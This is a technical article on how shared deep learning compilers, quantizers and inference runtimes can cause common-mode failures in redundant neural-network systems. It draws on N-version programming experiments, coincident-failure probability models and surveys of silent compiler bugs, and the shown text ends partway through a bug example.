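# Deep learning compilers, quantization and inference runtimes as sources of common-mode failure

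## From trained model to running code

A trained neural network consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a description of the operations that combine them with an input. Cameras, phones and graphics cards can't execute this directly, so a chain of software, called the toolchain, turns it into machine code. The toolchain includes the training framework, a converter, often a quantizer (which stores the numbers at lower precision to save memory and time), a compiler, libraries of ready-made numerical routines, and a runtime that loads the result and feeds it data. A deployment path is one particular combination of tools, versions, settings and hardware.

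Designers of systems that must not fail often have several units do the same task and compare their answers. With neural networks, the obvious approach is to train networks of different design on different data and hope that they make different mistakes. But there are far fewer toolchains than networks to choose from. If one compiler produced the running code for all the networks, a bug in it could in principle make them all wrong at the same time, however different they are. Whether this risk is serious or only theoretical depends on what the tools do to a network as they turn it into running code.

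### The path of one classifier

In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) trained a network small enough to describe in full. It sorts the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, into ten classes. Two convolutions slide small filters over the image. After each convolution, a ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and a pooling step keeps the largest value in each small patch. Three matrix multiplications then turn the result into ten scores, and the highest score gives the label. The network labels only 63.4% of test images correctly, which is poor, but a more accurate one would go through the same steps to become running code.

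Suppose the classifier starts as an ordinary Python program in PyTorch, a widely used training framework. PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025) documents how the program becomes a graph, a fixed list of operations on arrays of numbers. The exporter runs through the computation with example inputs, removes Python's control flow and data structures (with some exceptions), and records the input shapes for which this simplification is valid. It also hard-codes every argument that is not an array. The graph should give the same output as the Python program for every permitted input. But the exporter can fix a setting that an engineer meant to vary at the value it had during export, and the exported file will still run. Engineers call this a silent fault because it produces wrong output without a crash or error message.

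Next the exporter translates the graph into ONNX, an exchange format that many runtimes can read. Each PyTorch operation needs an equivalent among ONNX's operators, which come in numbered versions. This step can introduce errors if, for example, a translation rule misses that two operators with nearly the same name might treat the border of an image differently. The exporter can verify the finished file with ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's inference engine. By default, it optimizes the graph but skips this check.

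The runtime then rewrites the graph again before executing it. ONNX Runtime sorts its rewrites into three levels and enables nearly all of them unless the user objects. The basic level computes in advance whatever does not depend on the input, deletes operations that have no effect, and fuses neighbouring operations into one. Fusion saves time because intermediate results no longer travel to memory and back. Many image networks, for instance, follow a convolution with batch normalization, which subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by γ and adds β. If the convolution computes Wx + b, a single convolution can do both jobs with new weights and a new bias:

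W′ = γW/σ and b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β

In exact arithmetic, fusion does not change the network's output. A fusion rule that dropped β in some rare configuration would produce a network that ran at full speed but gave wrong scores. The small classifier has no batch normalization, but on a CPU its convolutions can be fused with the ReLU that follows them.

The order of the rewrites matters for redundancy. ONNX Runtime applies its basic rewrites before it divides the graph among "execution providers", interchangeable back ends that each do the arithmetic on a particular kind of chip. A fault in a basic rewrite would therefore affect the network on any chip. The more elaborate fusions, and the layout changes that reorder numbers in memory for faster reading, come after the division and apply only to some providers. Some of these later rewrites are approximations by design. According to ONNX Runtime,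 they lower the F1 score of BERT, a language model, by 0.02 points on a question-answering test.

If the classifier will run in 8-bit integers, a quantizer now inserts pairs of nodes at every layer boundary to convert values to integers and back, using scales it estimates from sample images. Some loss is normal. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that the 8-bit version chose a different class for 27 of 1,000 images, mostly ones the original had classified with low confidence. A badly chosen scale also changes some answers, so a faulty quantization is hard to tell from an ordinary lossy one.

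A convolution has many possible implementations, called kernels. To run the classifier on an NVIDIA graphics card, an engineer could use TensorRT, the company's compiler and runtime for inference, which also fuses layers, as NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance* shows. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes a build phase in which the software times the available kernels for each layer on the actual card and keeps the fastest. Other work on the card or a dip in clock speed can affect the timings, so two builds of the same file can contain different kernels. If one of those kernels is wrong for a certain array size, the defect can appear in only some builds. NVIDIA offers a way to keep the same kernels across builds. By default, it guarantees the finished "engine" only on the operating system, processor type, card model and TensorRT version used to build it.

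Selection can also go wrong at a coarser level. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra asked ONNX Runtime to use XNNPACK, a library of fast CPU kernels, for two larger networks. The session accepted the request, but every run used the default CPU provider. They had been comparing the default provider with itself, so they discarded the results. They noticed only because they had logged which provider each run used. Anyone who relied on the session's advertised list of providers would have believed that XNNPACK was active.

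Some kernels come prebuilt in a library, and a compiler generates others by translating loops over arrays into instructions for the chip. A wrong loop bound or a missing synchronization between parallel threads makes the instructions do something other than what the loops describe, sometimes only for arrays of unusual shapes. The runtime then allocates memory and runs the kernels. TensorRT lets intermediate arrays share a block of memory when their lifetimes do not overlap, which is safe as long as the software has worked out the lifetimes correctly. NVIDIA warns that two threads using one execution context at the same time will corrupt its state. Faults in the runtime can depend on load and timing, so they may not recur when an engineer runs the same image again.

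### Why correct programs give different answers

An engineer who runs the classifier along two deployment paths and compares the scores will usually find that they differ, even when no tool has a bug. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent. Every addition rounds its result to fit. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three numbers, 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

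(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost because the format has too few digits to hold it next to a number that large. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. Both lines are correct floating-point arithmetic. In a less extreme case, Thinking Machines added four numbers and their negatives, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders. They got 102 different sums, all of them tiny.

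Convolutions and matrix multiplications are mostly long sums. A kernel splits each sum into parts so that the chip can work on them in parallel, and another kernel, or a chip with wider registers, splits it at different points. Even one kernel library can change the order of the additions from one call to the next. Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics card and got the same bits every time, but when they multiplied one row alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other requests the server grouped with theirs.

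Sources differ on what causes variation between runs. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) focuses on atomic operations, in which parallel units add to a common total in whatever order they finish, and reports that the effect on deep learning can be extreme. Thinking Machines argues that running a language model rarely involves atomic additions, and that changes in batch size cause the variation. Both causes may be absent in a small classifier that handles one image at a time, where the choice of kernel matters more.

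*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on one machine with one software environment, and bitwise reproducible if it also gives exactly the same bits on different hardware. Many frameworks offer determinism, but PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) does not guarantee bitwise identical results across platforms, releases, or even individual commits to PyTorch's source code.

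Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran their classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards with three different processor designs. Under the default provider, all 1,000 test images gave byte-identical outputs on every board. When they kept the board fixed and switched only the provider, to a build in which XNNPACK was actually used, the outputs differed on all 1,000 images. On average about 15 of the 23 mantissa bits agreed, and no predicted label changed. The 8-bit version gave identical outputs throughout, probably because both providers then did the sums in integers, and integer addition gives the same result in any order unless it overflows.

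That is reassuring about labels, but it concerns one small network and ordinary photographs. In earlier work reviewed by Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, Schlögl and colleagues constructed images close to the boundary between two classes. The label for those images did change from one processor to another, because a rounding difference can decide a near tie. Rounding differences also affect anything that uses the scores themselves, such as an alarm that fires below a certain confidence.

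These permitted differences make faults harder to identify, because the size of a difference alone does not show whether it is a fault. On recent NVIDIA cards, PyTorch by default speeds up convolutions by using only the first 10 bits of each input's mantissa. This documented behaviour is a much coarser change than reordering a sum. According to PyTorch's documentation, the length of the vector (10²⁰, 10²⁰) also comes out as infinity in single precision, although the correct answer, about 1.4 × 10²⁰, would fit in the format. The documentation lists this as a limitation, not a bug, but the infinity would have the same effect on a braking system either way.

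Permitted differences can be distinguished from faults by their cause. A difference is permitted if it follows from a choice that the specification or the documentation leaves open, such as the order of a sum or the precision of an input. It is a fault if the code computes something other than the specified operation, for example by omitting a bias or starting a filter one pixel too far to the left. In practice engineers see only the outputs, so they set a tolerance and investigate whatever exceeds it. This method can miss small faults and flag harmless rounding. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, the outputs of the first convolution agreed in fewer than three mantissa bits on average, which an automatic check at that layer would likely flag, but agreement had recovered to about 15 bits by the final scores.

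### Redundancy and what defeats it

A redundant system has several channels, each of which computes an answer to the same task. With three channels, a voter can take the majority answer, so the system can tolerate one wrong channel. This works very well against random hardware failures, because a memory chip that fails in one computer does not affect the chips in the other two.

Design errors behave differently. Electropedia's *systematic fault* (2015), from the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, covers any fault that appears whenever particular conditions of use arise. Replacing the unit does not help, since the new one has the same design. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), taken from the safety standard IEC 61508, defines such a failure as one whose cause can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something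 similar. A compiler bug fits this description. Engineers who know the conditions that trigger such a failure can reproduce it by deliberately recreating them, according to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015).

Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of multiple items, "which would otherwise be considered independent of one another", from a single cause, and adds that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. Definitions of the related term common-mode failure differ. Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024) requires only that the items fail in the same way, and allows for different causes. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), which derives from the International Atomic Energy Agency, requires that they fail in the same way and from a single cause. Car makers follow the narrower usage. Their standard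 ISO 26262 treats common-mode failure as a type of common-cause failure, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*.

The narrower sense is the useful one for a shared toolchain because it separates failures the voter can detect from those it can't. Suppose a compiler bug spoils two of three image classifiers, and the healthy one answers "ship". If the spoiled two answer "truck" and "frog", this is a common-cause failure, but the voter has no majority and can at least raise an alarm or hand over to a fallback. If both answer "truck", the failure is common-mode, and the voter outvotes the healthy classifier and passes on the wrong answer. This is worse than a single classifier failing without an alarm, because the agreement looks like evidence that the answer is right.

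In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-mode failures. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), now has guidance on such failures in digital control systems. According to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), design defects can stay hidden through verification and testing until some event triggers them in all the redundant parts of a system. Systems are vulnerable, according to the guidance, when they have identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, or unidentified dependencies, especially where parts share resources. Two different neural networks have different model designs, but they may well run on identical copies of lower-level software, and the engineers may not have identified that dependency.

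### Two networks on one toolchain

Besides their small classifier, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra deployed two well-known image networks. MobileNetV2 was designed for phones and has 3.4 million parameters, while ResNet50V2 has 25.6 million and a quite different structure. If the two networks were channels of a safety camera, and separate teams had trained them on separate collections of photographs, they would be a diverse pair by the usual standards of machine learning.

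The two channels are no longer diverse below the framework. Both networks went through the same kind of 8-bit quantization with 200 sample images, were converted to the same file format, and ran in the same release of TensorFlow Lite, Google's runtime for small devices, which used XNNPACK's kernels. Both networks consist largely of convolutions, so if XNNPACK's 8-bit convolution were wrong under some condition, both channels would call the faulty code. They would fail on the same photograph only if it triggered the condition in both networks and the errors were large enough to change both answers. A fault close to the input is more likely to make both channels fail together. For example, if engineers build the same faulty image-resizing step into both graphs, it distorts the picture in the same way in both channels.

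Using different hardware may not remedy the problem. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran each network on two ARM processors, only one of which has a special instruction for 8-bit products. Timing measurements and XNNPACK's documented rules both suggest that the two chips executed different kernels. All the final outputs were nonetheless byte-identical, over 500 photographs per network. Quantization had changed the label on 40 photographs for MobileNetV2 and on 34 for ResNet50V2, and the changes were the same on both chips. This consistency is useful to someone maintaining a fleet of devices, but it means that the second chip can't be relied on to catch mistakes that quantization introduces on the first.

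A change of runtime may do no better. XNNPACK serves TensorFlow Lite and is also available as a provider in ONNX Runtime, so a team could move one channel to the other runtime and still end up in the same kernels. Many tools converge in this way:

| Lower layer | What it does | Tools that can rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| XNNPACK | CPU kernels | TensorFlow Lite, ONNX Runtime |
| oneDNN | Kernels for Intel and similar CPUs | PyTorch, TensorFlow |
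| cuDNN | Kernels for NVIDIA cards | PyTorch, TensorFlow, ONNX Runtime |
| rocBLAS and MIOpen | Kernels for AMD cards | PyTorch, TensorFlow |
| LLVM | General compiler that produces machine instructions | XLA, TVM, Triton |
| ptxas | NVIDIA's assembler, the last step before machine code | XLA, Triton, most custom NVIDIA kernels |
| CUDA driver | Loads and runs programs on NVIDIA cards | All of the above on NVIDIA cards, and TensorRT |

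The AMD row shows how a hardware quirk can affect all the software above it. On AMD's MI200 cards, certain 16-bit instructions replace extremely small numbers with zero. According to PyTorch's documentation, only the rocBLAS and MIOpen libraries use these instructions. But PyTorch may call rocBLAS for any ordinary linear layer and MIOpen for any convolution, and nearly every network contains one or the other. The documentation warns that some models may fail to train properly as a result, so PyTorch switches to other implementations for the part of training where the problem is most common. When a network is run without training, the original behaviour remains the default.

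Compilers that generate their own kernels avoid the vendors' libraries, which is one reason to consider them for a second channel. XLA (the compiler behind Google's JAX framework), the open-source TVM and the kernel language Triton have different origins and optimize in different ways. However, all three can pass their output to LLVM, and on NVIDIA hardware the code generally goes through NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, before it runs, so a bug in ptxas could affect all three.

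Engines can also fail together through the driver. After a "sticky" error on an NVIDIA card, every later call from the same process to that card fails until someone restarts the process or resets the card. NVIDIA warns that one misbehaving engine can disable others in this way, including engines built from different networks. Safety engineers would class this as a cascading failure, since one channel's breakdown causes the other's, but it is at least easy to detect. Running each engine in a separate process prevents most of these failures. NVIDIA's strongest protection on a single card is to partition the hardware, so that each process has its own memory and error domain. Neither measure protects against a silent fault in a kernel, because each process still loads a copy of the same code.

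## Probability models of redundancy with a shared toolchain

If two channels each fail on one demand in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one demand in a million. A demand is an occasion on which the system must respond, such as the arrival of a camera frame. Redundancy is appealing largely because of this multiplication. A fault in a shared toolchain makes the multiplication invalid, but so do other causes of dependence between failures, which software engineers began to study in the 1980s. Their experiments and models can be used to estimate how much a shared toolchain raises the probability of joint failure, and when the increase is negligible.

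### The Knight–Leveson experiment

N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, applies redundancy to software. Separate teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a voter takes the majority answer. The hope is that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

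Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a Pascal program for an imaginary missile defence. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Before acceptance, each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each student got a different set, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of 241 output values differed from a trusted reference program's.

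Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was wrong on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. If failures were independent, the expected number of cases with at least two failures would be 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher, compared with the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

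Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent the method, and several of his former students objected that the programming process had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a problem with a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also said that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence, and that their students' programs failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that it left less room for diversity than their own. Their best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed much as UCLA recommended, which also rejected independence. They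 said they had concluded only that independence did not hold for this one problem, not that redundancy was useless.

Voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.07% of cases for a single program to 0.004% for a group of three. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

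AI has made such experiments easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 acceptable programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting again helped, and more than two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when a single model had written all three.

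None of these experiments was designed to find compiler faults. Knight and Leveson prescribed one compiler at each university and gave all the students the same function for comparing real numbers. They supplied the function because harmless differences in the order of arithmetic had looked like failures in an earlier trial, but a mistake in it could have affected every program. The 2026 replication is more informative about tools because its three languages need different ones. Shape of Code counted coincident failures within each language and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. There were only 429 such cases overall, so nearly the same inputs must have caused failures in all three languages. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and a second toolchain does not protect against mistakes already in the source code.

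### Difficulty and dependence

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proposed that programmers who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. They illustrate the effect with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails on 25% of throws. The actual figure is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2, or 26%, because the same condition applies to both coins, even though neither influences the other.

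For software, let x be a particular demand and X a demand drawn at random from those that occur in use. The difficulty θ(x) is the probability that a program fails on x, if chance picks the program from all those that developers might have written for the task. Two programs picked independently then both fail with probability

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)]

Here E and Var are the mean and variance over demands. E[θ(X)] is the average failure rate of a single program, so its square is the probability that two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every demand is equally difficult, so even programs written by perfectly isolated teams should fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

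Assuming that programs fail independently can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example with five possible demands. One accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the difficulties of the other four range from 0.1 to 0.7. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.0034%. The correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high.

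In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a system needed 17 programs to achieve the failure probability that five would have reached if they failed independently. If more than half of all possible programs fail on some demand, adding programs makes the majority vote more likely to fail on it. A fault in shared toolchain code can push the difficulty close to 1 on the demands that trigger it, and then adding more channels built with that code will not help.

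Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. Suppose that one team uses development method A and the other method B, for instance with different programming languages or test procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] · E[θ_B(X)] + Cov[θ_A(X), θ_B(X)]

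The covariance, Cov, is positive if demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the extreme case, where no demand has any chance of causing failure under both methods, they never fail together.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also warn that diversity is not always worth having. If method B is very different from method A but much less reliable, a pair of programs built with A and B can be worse than two built with A. For three programs with a majority vote, one can construct cases where using different methods is worse than using a single one.

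### The toolchain as part of the method

Littlewood and colleagues count compiler defects among design faults, so it is natural to treat the choice of tools as part of the development method. For a neural network, the method then includes the architecture, the training data and the toolchain. It helps to split the difficulty in two. Let n_A(x) be the probability that network A would answer x wrongly even if every tool worked perfectly, and t_A(x) the probability that its toolchain spoils an answer that would have been right. If both are small, θ_A is roughly n_A + t_A, and likewise for B. The covariance then has four parts:

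Cov[θ_A, θ_B] ≈ Cov[n_A, n_B] + Cov[n_A, t_B] + Cov[t_A, n_B] + Cov[t_A, t_B]

Diverse architectures and training data mainly affect Cov[n_A, n_B], while a shared toolchain affects Cov[t_A, t_B]. If the tools cause errors in both channels on exactly the same demands, Cov[t_A, t_B] becomes the variance of t, which can't be negative. If the channels use tools with unrelated faults, it is close to zero. The two mixed terms are positive when tools tend to cause errors on pictures that are already hard. That is plausible for quantization, which mostly changed low-confidence labels in Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's experiment. A second toolchain would not remove this effect if it also quantized the network.

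Engineers don't know which faults a tool has when they choose it. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) accounts for this by adding to the Littlewood–Miller formula a term for random influences that affect both channels, such as the choice of a compiler. If one of ten suitable compilers ruins any network's answer on a certain demand, and an engineer picks one compiler at random for both channels, both fail on that demand with probability 1/10. With a separate random pick for each channel, the probability is 1/100. Salako and Strigini prove that when the two development processes are otherwise alike, separate picks are on average at least as good as a shared pick for a system that works as long as either channel does.

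An engineer can do better still by requiring two different compilers. In the imaginary case, the bad compiler can then never affect both channels, but the chance that it affects one doubles, from 1/10 with a shared compiler to 2/10. A nuclear plant whose protection system shuts the reactor down on a signal from either channel can accept this, because it still has a working channel. A car that must stop whenever its two channels disagree will stop more often.

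The models assume that a program either always fails on a given demand or never does. This assumption doesn't fit toolchain faults that depend on thread timing or on how many requests a server has grouped together, because the same demand can fail on one run and succeed on another. Salako and Strigini note that the models could instead use a probability of failure for each demand. One could also count the machine's state as part of the demand, but then two channels in different states would no longer face the same demand.

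The formulas also describe averages over all the programs a method might produce. There are few toolchains, and an engineer has to judge one particular pair of channels, which may be far better or worse than average. Nobody can measure θ(x) for a real project, because that would take many independently built versions. Most of the results concern systems in which one working channel is enough, but when two image classifiers disagree, it may be impossible to tell which one is working.

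### How much a small shared fault costs

A simple model can still give a rough estimate of how often both channels fail together. Suppose each channel fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, and a toolchain fault defeats both channels on a fraction q of demands. On the remaining demands, suppose each channel fails independently at rate r. Then q + (1 − q)r = 1/1,000, which determines r for a given q, and both channels fail together on a fraction q + (1 − q)r² of all demands.

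| Demands on which the toolchain fault defeats both channels | Its share of each channel's failures | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 11.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100.8 |

If a toolchain fault occurs on one demand in 100,000, the joint failure rate is eleven times what it would be if the channels failed independently. The fault causes 91% of joint failures but only 1% of each channel's failures, so engineers who study one channel at a time have little reason to prioritize it.

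Random testing finds such a fault slowly. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 failure-free demands, and that each tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many. By the same arithmetic, engineers would need about 460,000 random demands to be 99% sure of triggering this fault at least once, and they would still have to distinguish it from the channel's ordinary errors.

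The elevenfold increase assumes that the two networks otherwise fail independently, which is optimistic because a blurred or badly lit picture is probably hard for both. If difficult pictures already make them fail together on one demand in 10,000, the same toolchain fault adds only about a tenth to the joint failure rate. A shared toolchain therefore matters most to teams that have succeeded in making their networks different. Other teams may need better training data more urgently.

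### Three conditions for an undetected joint failure

The calculation took for granted that the fault defeats both channels at once. For this to happen without anyone noticing, three conditions must hold:

1. Both compiled models contain the trigger, meaning the operations, array sizes or settings that expose the fault.
2. The fault is active in both models on the same demand and makes both outputs wrong.
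3. The wrong outputs pass the comparison or vote.

These follow from working backwards. A joint failure goes undetected only if the check accepts the wrong outputs. The toolchain fault can have produced both of them only if it was active in both channels on that demand, and it can't be active in a model that doesn't contain the trigger. If T, A and U stand for the three conditions in order, then for any one fault

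P(undetected joint failure) = P(T) · P(A | T) · P(U | T and A)

where the bar means "given that". The product is exact and doesn't assume that the conditions are independent. In a finished system T is simply true or false, so P(T) expresses what the engineers don't know about their compiled models. Different networks can lower each of the three factors.

Architecture has most influence on the trigger. MobileNetV2 relies on depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel of an image's features separately, and ResNet50V2 doesn't use them. A fault confined to the depthwise kernel would not affect ResNet50V2. A fault in ordinary convolution might affect only array sizes that one of the two networks happens to use. Some evidence for this kind of protection comes from conventional software. Nogueira and colleagues cite earlier work on Galápagos, a system in which program variants written by a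 language model helped to mitigate compiler bugs. But different architectures give no protection from a fault in a shared step such as image resizing.

Even when both models contain the same faulty code, it may cause them to fail on different demands. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is safe in exact arithmetic but not with rounding. Their programs each failed between 71 and 206 times because of this mistake, but only eight cases made more than one of them fail. Other students forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Knight and Leveson attribute the difference in the number of failures to the algorithms around the fault.

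Something similar should hold for networks. If a shared kernel goes wrong only when a sum is unusually large, two networks with different weights will probably trigger the fault on different images. A fault that occurs whenever an image has an odd width will make both networks fail on every such image.

The chance that wrong outputs pass the check depends partly on how many wrong answers are possible. Two classifiers that choose among a thousand classes may well give different wrong labels, but two channels that decide only whether to brake will always agree when both are wrong. Some faults also make different networks output the same label. If a fault sets all the scores to zero, the step that picks the highest score may return the first class on the list, whatever the network. Because separately trained networks never produce identical scores, the check usually has to compare labels or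 decisions instead, which lets smaller errors through.

Knight and Leveson's critics emphasized the difference between similar and dissimilar wrong answers. Mark Joseph, one of Avizienis's former students, argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the coinciding errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when it needs one. Joseph's position makes sense for a train, which can stop when its computers disagree. Knight and Leveson's makes sense for an aircraft in flight, where even a detected joint failure may be a disaster for the passengers because the aircraft can't stop.

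The three factors can greatly change the earlier result. Suppose a shared kernel makes each channel's answer wrong on one demand in 100,000, only a tenth of these demands are the same for both channels, and the wrong labels agree half the time. The fault then causes an undetected joint failure on one demand in two million, less often than two independent channels would fail together by chance. If the fault is in the image-resizing step and the only possible outputs are "brake" and "don't brake", the rate goes back up to one in 100,000.

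## What surveys of reported bugs show

Most open-source toolchains have a public issue tracker where users report problems and developers discuss and fix them. The three conditions for an undetected joint failure can be checked against the real faults in these records. Since 2021, researchers have sampled reports about frameworks, converters, compilers and language-model servers, read the discussions and fixes, and sorted the bugs by symptom and cause.

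### How many reported bugs are silent

In 2021, Shen and colleagues published an early survey of reported bugs in three compilers, TVM, Glow and nGraph. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of those bugs that led to incorrect outputs at 26% (151 of 575). According to *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024), a review of the field, crashes and wrong code were the most common bugs in the compiler studies, and the stage that transforms the compiler's internal version of the network had the most bugs.

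For *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) collected 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the high-level interface to TensorFlow. Three of them read every report, and they kept 77 reproducible silent bugs that developers had fixed. Wrong calculations were the largest group, at 30%. Their definition of a silent bug is broad, and about a fifth of the bugs concerned displayed messages, such as a progress bar that filled the screen with hundreds of thousands of equals signs. In a much more serious case, a small model that had classified all its training examples correctly fell to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing between its two classes, after its user saved and reloaded it.

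Converters have a similar record. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) classified 100 failures from each of two converters that translate models to ONNX, one from PyTorch and one from TensorFlow. In 33% of cases, the converter produced a valid model that gave incorrect outputs. Nearly three quarters of the failures arose in the step that replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent.

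Li and colleagues' own survey covers PyTorch's compiler, which users turn on with torch.compile. The compiler records a program's operations as a graph, generates new kernels from the graph, and passes them to Triton or a C++ compiler. Li and colleagues found 2,542 reports from a two-year period that mentioned torch.compile, and narrowed them down to 116 silent bugs that developers had confirmed and explained. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines only the stage that records the graph. Of 123 bugs that developers had fixed, 88 caused crashes, 7 caused timeouts and 28 silently gave wrong results. The two samples come from the same tracker and overlapping periods, so some bugs may appear in both.

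Language models usually run in specialised runtimes called inference engines. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 bugs in five of these engines, including the popular vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected only silent errors and analysed 70 resolved cases from vLLM and another popular engine, SGLang.

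| Study | Software | Sample | Wrong output without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | TVM, Glow and nGraph | 575 bugs | 26% |
| Jajal and colleagues | Two ONNX converters | 200 failures | 33% |
| Liu and colleagues | Five inference engines | 929 bugs | 13% |
| Yuan and colleagues | First stage of PyTorch's compiler | 123 fixed bugs | 23% |
| Li and colleagues | PyTorch's compiler | 1,582 bug reports | 16% |
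| Li and colleagues | PyTorch's compiler | 138 high-priority reports | 41% |

The percentages vary partly because the researchers counted different things. For PyTorch's compiler, wrong outputs made up 16% of all bug reports but 41% of those that developers marked as high priority, probably because they consider wrong outputs more serious than most other symptoms.

A bug that triggers no error message may still be obvious to a person. Liu and colleagues found that, of the 102 bugs that made an inference engine produce wrong text, 37 produced garbled characters and 20 produced meaningless sentences. An image classifier's errors are not obvious in this way, because a wrong label looks just like a correct one.

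Silent faults also tend to have different causes from crashes. In the ONNX converters, incompatible software caused 47 crashes but only 7 wrong models, while errors in algorithms caused 7 crashes and 13 wrong models. Liu and colleagues linked environment problems, such as an unsupported back end or a missing library, to 237 crashes but only 15 cases of unexpected output. Most unexpected output came from mistakes in the engine's own functions. A team that has fixed every crash and installation problem may therefore have removed few silent faults.

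Gu and colleagues attribute 31% of the silent errors in vLLM and SGLang to the engine's general logic, 26% to its definition of a particular model, 25% to kernels and 19% to numerical precision. The precision problems involve no logical mistake. In one case, a running total in a 16-bit format lost so much accuracy that a model's results no longer matched those of the original. These are arguably permitted differences, not faults, although users reported them as bugs.

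### From trigger to wrong output

Li and colleagues describe a bug that starts with argwhere, an operator that returns a table of the positions where a condition holds. Memory is a single line of cells, so a program has to store a table either row by row or column by column. Argwhere stored this one column by column. The compiled code needed the second column, which begins after the end of the first, but it started reading at the second cell and so read numbers mostly from the first column. It then used those numbers as addresses and wrote its results in the wrong places. If the table has only one row, the second column does begin at the second cell, so a test with a single match should pass.

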